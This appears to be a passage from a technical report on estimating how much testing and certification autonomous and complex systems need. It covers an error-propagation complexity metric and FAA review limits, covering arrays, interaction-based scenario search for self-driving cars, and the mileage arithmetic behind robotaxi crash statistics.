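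For the two smaller systems, the group measured whether different people arrived at the same count, and reports high agreement without giving figures. Its counting rules help by having analysts leave out components whose outputs nobody uses, and count individual components but not the assemblies that contain them. But the count also depends on the level of detail in the diagram and on how finely the error model divides failures. For example, an analyst could list "wrong reading" as one type of failure or split it into "too high", "too low" and "frozen". Sheard and colleagues advise analysts to separate failures that have different effects or remedies, and to do so uniformly across the design, but two experienced analysts could follow that advice and still produce different error models.

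### Turning the count into a limit

To answer the FAA's question, the group had to convert the count into working time and compare it with the staff available. They divided the time taken to review each of the motor's safety cases by the design's complexity score. The average was 0.51 minutes per unit of complexity, which they used as the best case.

For the worst case, the group used the speed of software inspections, where experienced reviewers look for defects at about four pages an hour. At 40 sentences a page, that is 160 sentences an hour. Each box in a safety case diagram usually holds one sentence, so the original motor's 76 boxes would take about 28 minutes to review and the redesign's 40 would take 15. The average is 1.31 minutes per unit of complexity.

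The group then invented an aircraft's electronics from 140 subsystems, using its three examples as patterns for small, medium and large ones.

| Subsystem size | Number | Combined complexity | Minutes to review one, best case | Minutes to review one, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 1,650 | 8.1 | 22.2 |
| Medium | 30 | 960 | 15.2 | 44.4 |
| Large | 10 | 2,500 | 101.3 | 392.1 |
| **Total** | **140** | **5,110** | | |

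Reviewers go through the material once per hazard in each mode, because an error that is harmless with respect to one hazard may contribute to another. The group assumed 30 hazards and two modes, so the review requires 60 passes, which take about 137,000 minutes in the best case and 449,000 in the worst. Reviewers can concentrate for perhaps 180 minutes a day, 250 days a year. A team of four, with three reading and one overseeing, would need 3 to 10 years, or about 12 to 40 staff-years. Dividing by the system's 5,110 units of complexity gives 2.4 to 7.8 staff-years per thousand units.

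For the available effort, the group looked to the Boeing 787, an airliner on which the FAA spent about 200,000 staff-hours over eight years. That is 100 staff-years, and the group assumed that half went on electronics. The limits follow:

worst case: 50 ÷ 7.8 × 1,000 ≈ 6,400

best case: 50 ÷ 2.4 × 1,000 ≈ 21,000

On this basis, Sheard and colleagues tentatively recommend that the FAA regard electronics scoring below 6,400 as assurable, those scoring from 6,400 to 21,000 as borderline, and those scoring above 21,000 as too complex to assure. These limits apply only to a project with a review budget of 50 staff-years, and would rise or fall in proportion to that budget.

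### How much the limits depend on guesses

The paper calls its conversion factors speculative and says the boundary should be treated very cautiously. This caution is justified, because changing one assumption can move the limits a long way. With 15 hazards instead of 30, both limits would double. An appendix containing an earlier version of the calculation assumes that electronics took only 20 to 40 per cent of the FAA's effort on the 787. At 20 per cent, the limits would be about 2,600 and 8,300, though the appendix arrives at 2,500 and 20,000 by a slightly different method. The main text also gives the lower conversion factor as 2.83 in one place and 2.4 in another. Using 2.83 would reduce the upper limit to about 17,700.

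The review speeds also rest on little evidence. The best-case speed comes from one person reading two short documents about a system with five sources of error. The group acknowledges that someone had already reviewed the documents, and that this person may have been reading to understand them rather than to find mistakes. The worst-case speed relies on one author's experience of software inspections, and the group reports no timed inspection of a safety case. The group also excluded the time reviewers need to learn about the system and decide whether they trust the test results. For an autonomous system, deciding whether to trust a simulator could take longer than reading the argument.

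The calculation also seems to handle modes incorrectly. The formula adds up all of a system's modes, so a system with two similar modes should score about twice as much as a system with one. But the total of 5,110 comes from scores for a single mode, while the review time covers two. An engineer who totals every mode and compares the result with 6,400 would therefore count the extra modes twice.

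The group offers the 787 as a partial check, because the effort it calculated for its invented aircraft is similar to what the FAA spent on the 787. This shows that the invented workload is a believable size. But nobody calculated the 787's error propagation complexity, so the comparison can't show that effort rises with that count. The group also concedes in the appendix that the assumptions do not match the circumstances of the 787's certification.

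The assumption of a linear relationship is doubtful. Some hazards need only a short argument, while others might need one that addresses every possible propagation. Reviewers can also combine arguments. If one argument covers all four software partitions in the wheel-brake example, their contribution falls from 8 to 2. Sheard and colleagues suggest counting groups of equivalent cases where this happens, but an analyst would have to know which cases are equivalent before anyone has written the safety case.

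A fixed limit may not stay right for long. Sheard told Miller that the Wright brothers' aeroplane was the most complex thing that had ever flown, but looks simple today because engineers have better theories and tools. A new method of analysis might make it easier to assure a system that reviewers could not confidently call safe this year. The system's error propagation complexity would not change, but reviewers would need less time per unit, so the limit would rise.

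### The severity of an error

The formula gives the same weight to a failure that makes a cabin light flicker and one that pushes the aircraft's nose down. This is not necessarily a flaw, because the count is meant to estimate the length of the argument, not the danger. But reviewers should spend longer on the paths that could kill people, and a prediction of review time should account for that.

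The Boeing 737 MAX shows what an unweighted count can miss. In 2017, the year Sheard and colleagues published their report, the FAA certified this version of the 737, which had an automatic function called MCAS to counteract a potential stall. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, because MCAS activated repeatedly, according to *Boeing 737 Crashes* (2022), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission review of the lessons for nuclear control systems. The crashes also cast doubt on an assumption behind the limits, that systems already flying are safe and therefore belong in the lowest complexity category.

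Carnegie Mellon University's *Continuous Safety Risk Evaluation by Example* (2019) sets out an error model for an automatic flight-control function. It lists two design issues that the model could later include: repeated activation can move a control surface without limit, and the movement the function can command increases from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Neither change requires a new component, connection or type of failure, so an engineer could make both without changing the error propagation complexity, even though reviewers would have far more cause for concern.

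The same slides point to a possible remedy, which is to attach a probability to each failure. For example, they put engine failure at 1 in 650,000 flight hours, based on historical data. Analysts could then weight each path by its likelihood and potential harm. For a new system, however, they would need estimates of the probabilities that testing is supposed to provide.

### Applying the count to autonomous systems

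Error propagation complexity reflects the extra work of testing changes of control better than a single level of autonomy does. A car that hands control back to its driver has connections that operate only during the handover, and Sheard and colleagues tell analysts to treat such a transition as a separate mode. If a component switches modes independently of the rest of the system, the analyst may have to consider pairs of modes. For example, a robot with three driving modes and a two-mode camera would have six combinations.

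The error model can also include people. Carnegie Mellon University's slides treat the pilot as a component whose probability of error depends on whether the pilot knows about the automatic function. An analyst could say that the driver of a level 3 car may respond late, wrongly or not at all, and that each failure affects both steering and braking. The driver then contributes 3 × 2 = 6. A loose connector with the same number of failure types and the same fan-out would also contribute 6, but it may need only an afternoon on a test bench, while testing the driver's response can take hundreds of people.

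The failures of learned components are harder to list. A developer can work out how a conventional sensor fails from its design, because wires break and messages get lost in familiar ways, but can't do the same for a neural network that detects pedestrians. The developer could still name four types of failure, since the network might miss a person, report one who isn't there, put a person in the wrong place or respond too late. If the detector feeds both the route planner and the emergency brake, it adds 4 × 2 = 8 to the count. A simple laser scanner that stops the robot when anything comes within a metre could have the same failure types and connections, so it would also add 8. But the network would probably need far more testing, because its misses may depend on clothing, posture, light and much else that the designers never specified.

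The analyst could divide "misses a person" into smaller categories, such as people with umbrellas, people in wheelchairs and children behind parked cars. Using forty categories instead of the original four would raise the detector's contribution from 8 to 80. The network's design provides no rule for when to stop dividing, so a careful team might produce a much higher count than a careless one for the same robot. Even a long list can omit the category that causes an accident.

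The formula can even give a better score to a design that is harder to assure. Suppose a robot passes camera data through a chain of five programs that detect objects, track them, predict their movements, plan a route and control the wheels. If each program has three types of failure, the five contribute 15. If one neural network replaces them all and sends its commands straight to the wheels, it contributes 3. The change removes the internal connections from the diagram, but it also removes the points where testers could have found out which stage went wrong.

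This happens because the formula treats each component as a black box. Sheard and colleagues deliberately designed it to measure the difficulty that connections add, and left the inside of each component to unit testing under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. This approach suits a braking computer whose engineers can state exactly what each piece of code must do, but it suits a neural network much less, because verifying the network may be the largest job in the project.

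The authors suggest that analysts could weight each component by its likelihood of error, by the level of assurance regulators demand, or by the error propagation complexity of its own subcomponents. The last option doesn't help with a neural network, whose millions of internal connections don't correspond to separate arguments in a safety case. Weighting the network by its likelihood of error would be more sensible, but someone would have to estimate that likelihood from experience with similar networks, and the metric's prediction might then depend mostly on that estimate.

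The system's boundary is another difficulty. Sheard and colleagues had no trouble deciding how errors enter a motor or a set of brakes, but they warn that this could be harder for a system that interacts directly with people or the atmosphere. Almost every autonomous vehicle interacts with both. The stepper-motor table has a single row for the environment, with three types of failure. A single row for a city pavement would leave out most of what makes a robot hard to test there.

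### Hazards without a failure

The error model assumes that something breaks and the consequences spread. Sheard and colleagues acknowledge that some hazards do not fit this pattern, and they name three groups that the formula omits.

Emergent behaviour can be dangerous even when every component works properly. A delivery robot's obstacle avoidance might steer left to give a pedestrian more room while its route follower steers right to get back on course. Both components meet their specifications, but together they make the robot weave across the pavement. The count does not include this hazard because neither component has passed on an error. This omission is serious because the metric is based on the importance of interactions, and DNV's argument that safety arises from interactions applies to these cases as much as to failures.

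Concurrency defects come from the timing of programs that run simultaneously. In a race condition, the result depends on which program finishes first. In a deadlock, each program waits for the other and neither proceeds. These defects can be hard to reproduce because they may appear only when several events coincide within a few milliseconds. Autonomous systems often run perception, planning and control in parallel, which creates many opportunities for such defects.

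The remaining omission is cybersecurity, because the error model covers only accidental failures, whereas an attacker can choose the message that does the most damage. The group proposed to extend its work with safety engineer Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). An analyst using STPA draws the system as a set of controllers and the things they control, then asks which commands would be unsafe if given, withheld or given at the wrong time. The group wanted to treat the parts and links in this diagram as places where an attacker could alter messages or block a service.

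STPA could also help with emergent behaviour, because an unsafe command can arise without a broken component. The FAA sponsored a joint evaluation of STPA's use in aircraft development, safety assessment and certification, with experts from European and Brazilian regulators, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA. The group evaluated STPA as a way of finding hazards, but a metric would still need a formula to turn those hazards into a number, which the group did not supply.

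### Proposed extensions and later use

Sheard's presentation lists credit for familiar parts first among topics for further research. A braking unit that has flown for ten years should need less review than a new one with the same connections. If reviewers had already cleared 120 of the hypothetical aircraft's 203 propagations, one could argue that only 83 remain. But it is hard to decide when the earlier work still applies. The old unit may now receive data from a new sensor, or a slightly different configuration may create a new hazard. Retraining a neural network raises the same question, because the behaviour may change anywhere even though the connections stay the same.

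Sheard and colleagues also want to know how doubts about individual arguments accumulate. Suppose each of the aircraft's 203 arguments has a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct and mistakes are independent. The chance that all are correct is 0.999²⁰³, or about 82 per cent. With 6,400 arguments, it is below 1 per cent. A mistaken argument does not necessarily mean that the aircraft is dangerous, because other protections may exist. Still, the calculation suggests that high complexity may not only take more time but also leave more uncertainty, which a figure in staff-years does not show.

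Other proposed extensions would adjust the count for reviewers' limited short-term memory, the level of detail in the design, and how well the manufacturer organises its evidence. The group expects a structured safety case to be much easier to review than a pile of documents, so two aircraft with the same score could need different amounts of review work.

The most important proposal was to try the formula on a real aircraft programme in the 2017 fiscal year, or on a finished one if no manufacturer would share current data. The trial would have compared the formula's estimates with the time and money that certification took, and tested whether experienced certifiers agreed with the limits. Nobody seems to have published the results of such a trial, or any other comparison of error propagation complexity with recorded certification effort. The formula is therefore available early, as required,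 and there is some evidence that it is repeatable, but nobody seems to have shown that it predicts effort on new systems or improves on a count of parts.

The group's other suggested uses depend less on the conversion into staff-years. Manufacturers could compare two designs for the same product, or track the count during development as a sign of growing risk. In a September 2017 talk, Sheard recommended assessing the complexity of individual components and of the interfaces between systems, so that the worst ones get extra attention in development and test planning. A delivery-robot team could list each component's contribution to the count and examine the largest first. The stepper motor example is a reason for caution in these uses too, because its two designs differed by only one point, but the reviewer needed 50% more time for one than for the other.

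## Combinations of conditions in the system's surroundings

Error propagation complexity covers a machine's surroundings in a single row of a table. On a competing view, the variety of situations a machine may encounter affects the difficulty of testing more than anything inside the machine.

Measurements of an autonomous system alone cannot predict the extra testing needed when its surroundings change. For example, if a company moves a delivery robot from a hospital to a city pavement without changing its hardware or software, its level of autonomy and the connections between its components stay the same. But testers must now account for rain, kerbs, dogs, cyclists and low sun.

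A condition matters to testers only if it can change what the machine does. Darkness may stop a camera from working but makes little difference to a laser scanner, which supplies its own light. The list of relevant conditions therefore depends on both the machine and the place, so a planner can't draw it up from a map alone.

### The arithmetic of ten factors

Testers call a condition that can vary a factor, and they divide its range into a few values. For the pavement robot, the values of light might be full daylight, low sun, dusk, street lighting and darkness. If the team lists ten factors with five values each, the number of combinations is

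5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

Ten factors with five possible values each give about 9.8 million combinations. At one minute per simulated run, a single computer would need 18.6 years to test them all. A thousand computers would need about a week, so a well-equipped team could simulate every combination. But each further factor multiplies the total by five. Twenty factors give about 95 trillion combinations, which would take the thousand computers 181,000 years.

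The raw total is a poor metric because it depends heavily on how the person counting divides each factor. An engineer who uses six values per factor instead of five gets 60,466,176 combinations, over six times as many, for the same robot on the same street. Taking base-ten logarithms reduces the difference to 7.8 against 7.0. The total also includes combinations that cannot occur, such as deep snow on a hot afternoon.

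### Covering arrays

Testers need far fewer tests if most failures happen when just a few factors take particular values. They can then cover every combination of values for any two, three or four factors, rather than for all ten. The number of factors considered together is the interaction strength, *t*, and engineers call the method combinatorial or *t*-way testing.

A covering array of strength *t* is a table in which each row is a test and each column is a factor. For any *t* columns, every combination of their values appears in at least one row. Here is a covering array of strength 2 for three factors with two values each.

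| Test | Light | Ground | Pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Empty |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Crowded |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Crowded |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Empty |

The three factors have eight combinations. These four tests include every pair of values, such as night with wet ground, but they leave out a crowded, wet pavement at night. If the robot fails only in that combination, the team needs strength 3, which with only three factors means running all eight tests.

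The reduction in tests grows with the number of factors because each test covers many small combinations at once. In an example from NIST (2019), ten effects that are each on or off have 1,024 combinations. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten effects, and each choice has eight settings, so the tests must cover 960 three-effect settings. Twelve tests are enough, according to the tables in Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), *Covering and radius-covering arrays*.

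An array of interaction strength *t* needs at least *v*ᵗ rows, because any *t* factors with *v* values each have *v*ᵗ combinations and a single row can include only one of them. Raising the strength by one therefore multiplies this minimum by *v*.

The number of factors has a much smaller effect, because the array grows roughly with the logarithm of that number. For pairs of on/off factors, *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (Colbourn, 2004) gives an exact formula, under which ten tests cover up to 126 factors. With five values per factor, the smallest array for pairs that Colbourn and colleagues list has 36 tests for ten factors, and the reference chapter *Combinatorial Testing* gives 45 for twenty. The same pattern holds at higher strengths. At strength 4 with six values per factor, NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists 3,713 tests for ten factors, 6,015 for twenty and 7,473 for thirty.

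The first two columns below show the sizes Colbourn and colleagues give for the pavement robot's ten factors with five values each. The times assume one minute per simulated run and, as in the hospital robot example, two hours of staff time per live run.

| Strength | Smallest array known in 2010 | Proven lower limit | Time in simulation | Staff time for live tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 29 | 36 minutes | 72 hours |
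| 3 | 185 | 145 | 3 hours | 370 hours |
| 4 | 1,245 | 725 | 21 hours | 2,490 hours |
| 5 | 8,169 | 3,625 | 6 days | 16,338 hours |
| 6 | 44,368 | 16,875 | 31 days | 88,736 hours |
| 10 (everything) | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 | 18.6 years | 19.5 million hours |

At strength 4, the team runs one test for about every 7,800 combinations. Mathematicians may have found smaller arrays since 2010, but none can be smaller than the proven limit. A team may need more tests than the table shows, because some of the ready-made arrays in NIST's library are substantially larger than the best known, as Grömping notes in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners*.

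### How many factors it takes to cause a failure

The right strength depends on how failures arise in practice. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted the conditions that had to hold at once to trigger each recorded failure. If a microwave oven's controller fails only when the power is high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two.

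One study compared 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system that stores and processes scientific data with earlier results for other software. In 15 years of US medical device recalls, 109 cases included enough detail to count the conditions that triggered the failure. Tests of every pair of settings could have detected 97 per cent of these flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions to trigger it. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered over 70 per cent of failures, and none needed more than six.

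None of the reviewed software had a failure that took a combination of more than six conditions to trigger. In *Our Research Program*, NIST reports the same maximum across thousands of later failure reports. It calls this pattern the "interaction rule" in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, but acknowledges that testing all four-way to six-way combinations still doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

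One of the earlier results concerned an autonomous system, the Remote Agent software that planned operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention. Tests of all pairs of inputs found over 80 per cent of the flaws that made its planner give wrong plans or fail to find one, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. The researchers didn't investigate what strength would have caught the rest, so the necessary strength is unknown for the most relevant of these systems.

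The records may also understate how many conditions a failure can need. A failure that needs eight conditions would rarely occur, and an engineer who saw it might be unable to reproduce it. Over two-thirds of the medical recalls gave too little detail to count the conditions. However, Kuhn and colleagues found that failures in products already in use were easier to trigger than those in development projects, which is the opposite of what one would expect if testing removed the simple faults and left the complex ones.

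A covering array also includes only the values that the testers thought of. The Ariane 5 rocket failed because of a single condition, a horizontal velocity higher than that of its predecessor, Ariane 4. Varying velocity alone could have exposed the fault, but not if the testers had taken their values from Ariane 4's flights.

Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, and most robots run such software. For example, a pedestrian who steps off the kerb and then back on presents a different problem from one who does the reverse. Continuous quantities such as speed are also difficult, because testers must divide them into classes and assume that the system handles every value in a class the same way.

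Failures in autonomous systems may also be intermittent. If the robot fails one time in twenty when a certain combination occurs, the team needs 59 runs of that combination for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. An array guarantees only one run of each combination, and running the whole strength-4 array 59 times would take 73,455 tests.

### When designed experiments work

Covering arrays help testers find failures. To learn how well a system performs across its whole state space, engineers use design of experiments, a branch of statistics. They choose a small set of test points and infer the performance between them. Tate and Sparrow give four conditions under which this method solves the problem of a large state space. The table applies each condition to their example of a car tyre and to the delivery robot.

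| Condition | Tyre | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Testers know which factors matter | Physics identifies them | The pattern on a coat may affect whether the robot detects the wearer |
| There are not too many of them | Surface, water, temperature and a few others | A street scene can vary in hundreds of ways |
| Performance changes smoothly between test points | Grip falls gradually as a road gets wetter | The robot may detect a person from one angle and miss the same person from a slightly different one |
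| Testers know beforehand where performance may change sharply | Engineers can estimate the speed at which a tyre starts to ride on top of the water | Nobody can say which angles will cause trouble |

Tate and Sparrow expect that autonomous systems will generally fail to meet all four conditions, because autonomy has no equivalent of tyre physics. They argue this without test data, and it probably applies more to some systems than to others. A shuttle that follows simple rules on one campus route might meet the conditions well enough. Testers can check for smoothness by predicting results at new points and then running those tests, although a few accurate predictions don't rule out a sharp change elsewhere.

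Engineers can sometimes avoid searching the whole state space by working backwards from an accident. They identify the states that could lead to it, then ask how the system could reach them. Tate and Sparrow point out that this may not be feasible when a neural network's output helps produce the dangerous state, because engineers generally can't determine which inputs would lead to that output.

They conclude that test teams need tools that search for problems by using the results so far to decide which part of the state space to explore next. In 2018 such tools were in development, but none was standard yet.

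### Vehicles that react to each other

The search is harder when the surroundings include other agents that react. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, compares an agent and its environment to players in a game. A self-driving car controls its own speed and steering, but must anticipate how other drivers and pedestrians will respond. Reactions can also produce results that nobody intended, as in Tate and Sparrow's example of gridlock, which emerges from the behaviour of individual drivers.

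Reactions greatly increase the number of possible cases. If three other road users each choose one of three actions and keep to it, there are 3³ = 27 cases. If each instead chooses at five successive moments, depending on what the others have done, there are 27⁵ = 14,348,907 possible sequences, which is more than the number of combinations of the ten factors.

Simulators often avoid this by using scripted traffic, which follows a fixed path or a simple rule. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a collision that such a test can miss. A self-driving car avoids a scripted car, but the two collide when the self-driving software controls both, with the same starting points and destinations.

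The search tool EVITA generates scenarios in which the software under test drives every car. It begins with ten random scenarios, which specify where the cars start, how fast they are going, where they are heading and how any traffic lights change. A genetic algorithm then alters and recombines the scenarios over many rounds, favouring those with many interactions, a mix of interactions unlike that in earlier scenarios, and few cars. An interaction is a change in a car's planned path that was probably caused by something nearby, such as another car or a red light.

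Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with DoppelTest, an earlier tool that searches directly for collisions and traffic violations. They tested FrenetiX, an open-source motion planner, on five highway and suburban road networks with two to eight cars. They also tested Baidu's Apollo, an industrial driving system, on one urban street layout with two to five cars. They repeated every experiment ten times and gave both testing tools the same time budget.

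With FrenetiX, EVITA produced more interactions and more kinds of collision on all five networks, and more collisions in total on four of them. With Apollo, it found 53 collisions of 14 kinds, while DoppelTest found 30 of 4 kinds. A collision's kind depends on the point of impact, relative speed and relative angle, which allows 968 possible kinds. EVITA took about half a minute to generate and run a FrenetiX scenario, and up to a minute and a half for an Apollo one.

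The EVITA paper concludes that more diverse interactions lead to more diverse collisions. The FrenetiX results support this, but the Apollo results don't. On the urban streets, DoppelTest triggered about as many interactions as EVITA, and slightly more kinds, but found far fewer kinds of collision. Some other feature of EVITA's scenarios probably helped it find more. The number of kinds of interaction covered is therefore a doubtful substitute for the number of failures found.

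The experiment also does not show how test effort grows with the number of cars. Most of EVITA's scenarios had two to four cars, partly because the algorithm rewards small scenarios. On two of the networks it still generated many scenarios with seven or eight, and the authors suggest that complex roads need more vehicles to produce a wide range of interactions. Every car in a scenario also ran the same software, while a real robotaxi shares the road with human drivers and other companies' vehicles.

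### Images and language

These methods all assume that someone can describe a situation with a short list of factors, but a camera image doesn't come with such a list. If each pixel is a factor, even a 20-by-20 black-and-white image has 2⁴⁰⁰ (about 10¹²⁰) possible versions. Testing a few pixels at a time wouldn't help, because so few can't show whether a pedestrian is present. Language has the same problem, since a twenty-word request from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁸⁰ possible forms. Most are nonsense, but changing one word in a sensible request can reverse its meaning.

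A team can take the factors from what its images show. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes measures of how many *t*-way combinations a set of tests includes, even if nobody designed the set for that purpose. To apply the same idea to images it already has, the team labels each image by light, weather, the person's posture and so on, then calculates the share of possible combinations that occur.

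Ten labels with five values each give 45 pairs of labels and 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs of values. If the collection contains 900 of them, its two-way coverage is 80 per cent. The team can list the 225 missing pairs, perhaps including wheelchairs at dusk, and photograph them. It can also compare the training images with images from the robot's future route to find combinations that occur on the route but not in training. For language, the labels might be the topic, the dialect, the length of the request and whether it contains spelling mistakes.

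High coverage of combinations of conditions can't show that a set of tests is adequate, although low coverage can show that it isn't. Two photographs with identical labels can differ in a shadow that changes a neural network's output, so success on one is weak evidence about the other. The Department of Defense warns that black-box components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios, which can include scenes with the same labels as tested ones.

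The measure also loses one of its benefits when applied to a neural network. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei show that a test set exercises every branch of a program's code if it meets a certain condition on its combinatorial coverage. This helps with ordinary software, where different inputs trigger different branches. But many neural networks perform the same sequence of operations on every image, so a single image may exercise nearly all of the code.

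### Why distance driven is a weak measure of coverage

Companies often describe the testing of self-driving cars by the distance driven, which is easy to record but doesn't measure how varied the conditions were. Most kilometres repeat conditions the car has already met. A car that drives a million kilometres on a 20-kilometre loop of motorway completes 50,000 laps of the same road, while one that drives the same distance in forty cities gets a much more varied test.

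Ordinary driving also takes a long time to produce rare combinations. Suppose four factors each take a rare value on 5 per cent of kilometres, independently of one another. All four coincide on 0.05⁴ of kilometres, or once every 160,000 kilometres on average. With six such factors, the average is once every 64 million kilometres. A covering array whose strength is at least the number of factors includes the combination by design. Assuming independence makes some combinations look rarer than they are, because ice, darkness and cold tend to occur together. But drivers avoid bad conditions when they can, which reduces the number of difficult kilometres.

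Driving on real roads has an advantage over a designed set of tests because it includes conditions that nobody listed, and each occurs about as often as customers will meet it. Developers need such data to estimate how often a system fails, although showing that failures are rare takes a very long distance. They could learn more from the same driving by labelling each stretch of the log with its conditions and reporting the combinations covered as well as the kilometres.

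### What a planner could count

For a covering array, a rough formula for the number of tests is

tests ≈ *c* · *v*ᵗ · log *k*

where *k* is the number of relevant factors, *v* is the number of values per factor, *t* is the interaction strength and *c* is a constant that depends on how efficient the array is. This estimates trials rather than labour or calendar time.

The number of relevant factors is the easiest to obtain early, since a planner can list them from the operational design domain and the choice of sensors. If the team uses covering arrays, an error in the list has little effect on the number of tests. For strength 4 and six values per factor, doubling the factors from ten to twenty raises NIST's figure for the number of tests by about 60 per cent. Omitting a factor affects the results more than the number of tests, because the tests may never vary it.

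The interaction strength matters much more, and planners know less about it. In the ten-factor example, going from strength 4 to strength 5 increases the smallest known array more than sixfold. Kuhn and colleagues suggest choosing the strength from the failure history of similar systems. If no failure in a long record needed more than four conditions, testers might cover all five-way combinations. A new kind of autonomous system may have no such record. If a planner knows only that the strength should be between 4 and 6, the estimate ranges from 1,245 to 44,368 tests.

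Another possible predictor is the number of agents that can react to the machine at the same time. For the delivery robot, these are the people, dogs and vehicles close enough to affect its next few seconds, but not parked cars or people across the street. A planner can estimate the number from video of the route before the robot exists, using a counting rule such as the most agents within ten metres at once during the busiest hour. The calculation for three road users suggests that the number of possible sequences rises very steeply with this count, but it is unclear how many of those sequences developers need to test.

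The openness of the operational design domain is harder to measure. One option is the Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians use to judge how much of a population a sample has missed. An observer walks the robot's route and records each encounter by kind. The share of encounters whose kind appeared only once approximates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind. If 40 of 1,000 encounters on the pavement were of kinds seen only once, the next encounter would have about a 4 per cent chance of being of a new kind. In a hospital corridor, the count might be 2 in 1,000, or 0.2 per cent. The result depends on how finely the observer divides the kinds, so both places must be surveyed with the same categories for a fair comparison. The estimate also assumes that conditions on the route stay the same, so a survey done in June is of little use for predicting encounters in January.

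## Failure modes and how rare failures must be

Two machines that operate in the same conditions can need very different amounts of testing, because their developers have different failures to rule out. A robot that delivers hot soup can scald someone, which is not a risk for a robot that photographs potholes on the same pavement. On this view, test difficulty depends on a system's failure modes, which are the distinct ways it can do something unacceptable, and on how rare each must be.

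### Requirements that something never happens

Testers can show in a few dozen climbs that a delivery robot meets a requirement to climb kerbs, but they cannot prove that it meets a requirement not to drive into a child, however many trips it completes without incident.

Tate and Sparrow observe that in most current military systems, only safety and cybersecurity create "must not" requirements, which separate authorities certify outside the main test programme. Autonomy adds many more such requirements, and Tate and Sparrow doubt that the usual military way of managing risk can cope with them. Managers normally place each known risk on a five-by-five grid and concentrate on those that are serious and reasonably likely, at around 5 per cent. This approach leaves out an autonomous system's unidentified catastrophic risks. Evidence about those risks must also persuade people outside the programme.

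Some prohibitions are much easier to satisfy than others. If a robot must not exceed 6 km/h, engineers can fit a motor that cannot drive it any faster. No simple device keeps the robot from hitting a child, because the robot first has to recognise the child. Counting the prohibitions in a specification is therefore a poor guide to difficulty unless the easy ones are counted separately from the hard ones.

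### The number of failure-free trials

Since trials can't prove "never", testers replace it with a maximum failure rate and a level of confidence. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want confidence *C* need enough trials to bring that chance down to 1 − *C*, which gives

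*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −ln(1 − *C*) / *p*

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. At 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

Showing that a robot fails on fewer than 1 trip in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trips without a failure, and showing that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 takes about 3 million. If a trip lasts ten minutes, a single robot needs 500 hours for the first target and 57 years for the second.

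Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a robot's probability of failure per trial is below *p* takes about 3/*p* trials if it never fails during the test, and about 4.7/*p* if it fails once. For a test with no failures, raising the confidence to 99 per cent multiplies the number of trials by only about 1.5, while making *p* ten times lower multiplies it by ten.

The 95 per cent is the chance that a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would fail the test, so such a system has a 5 per cent chance of passing. One that fails half as often has a 22 per cent chance of passing, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74 per cent chance. Developers therefore need a system much better than the requirement to be fairly sure of passing.

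Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would need

*n* ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

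That is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, a developer would have to observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Testing safer cars would take even longer, because deaths would be rarer.

Less severe harms are easier to measure. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so the same formula gives about 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. The mileage needed to test the same car on the same roads therefore varies more than a hundredfold depending on the harm being measured.

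### What robotaxi fleets have shown

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. The project became the robotaxi company Waymo, which reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the districts where its cars drive most.

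| Harm | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. Although 3 is a small count, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

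These are the company's own figures, but it bases them on crash reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the data for others to check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, independently analysed Waymo's safety record in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found that over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police.

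The IIHS researchers first had to decide what counted as a failure, because self-driving companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Across all companies, they looked at 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged and judged only 22 per cent serious enough for a typical driver to report. They could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their mileage.

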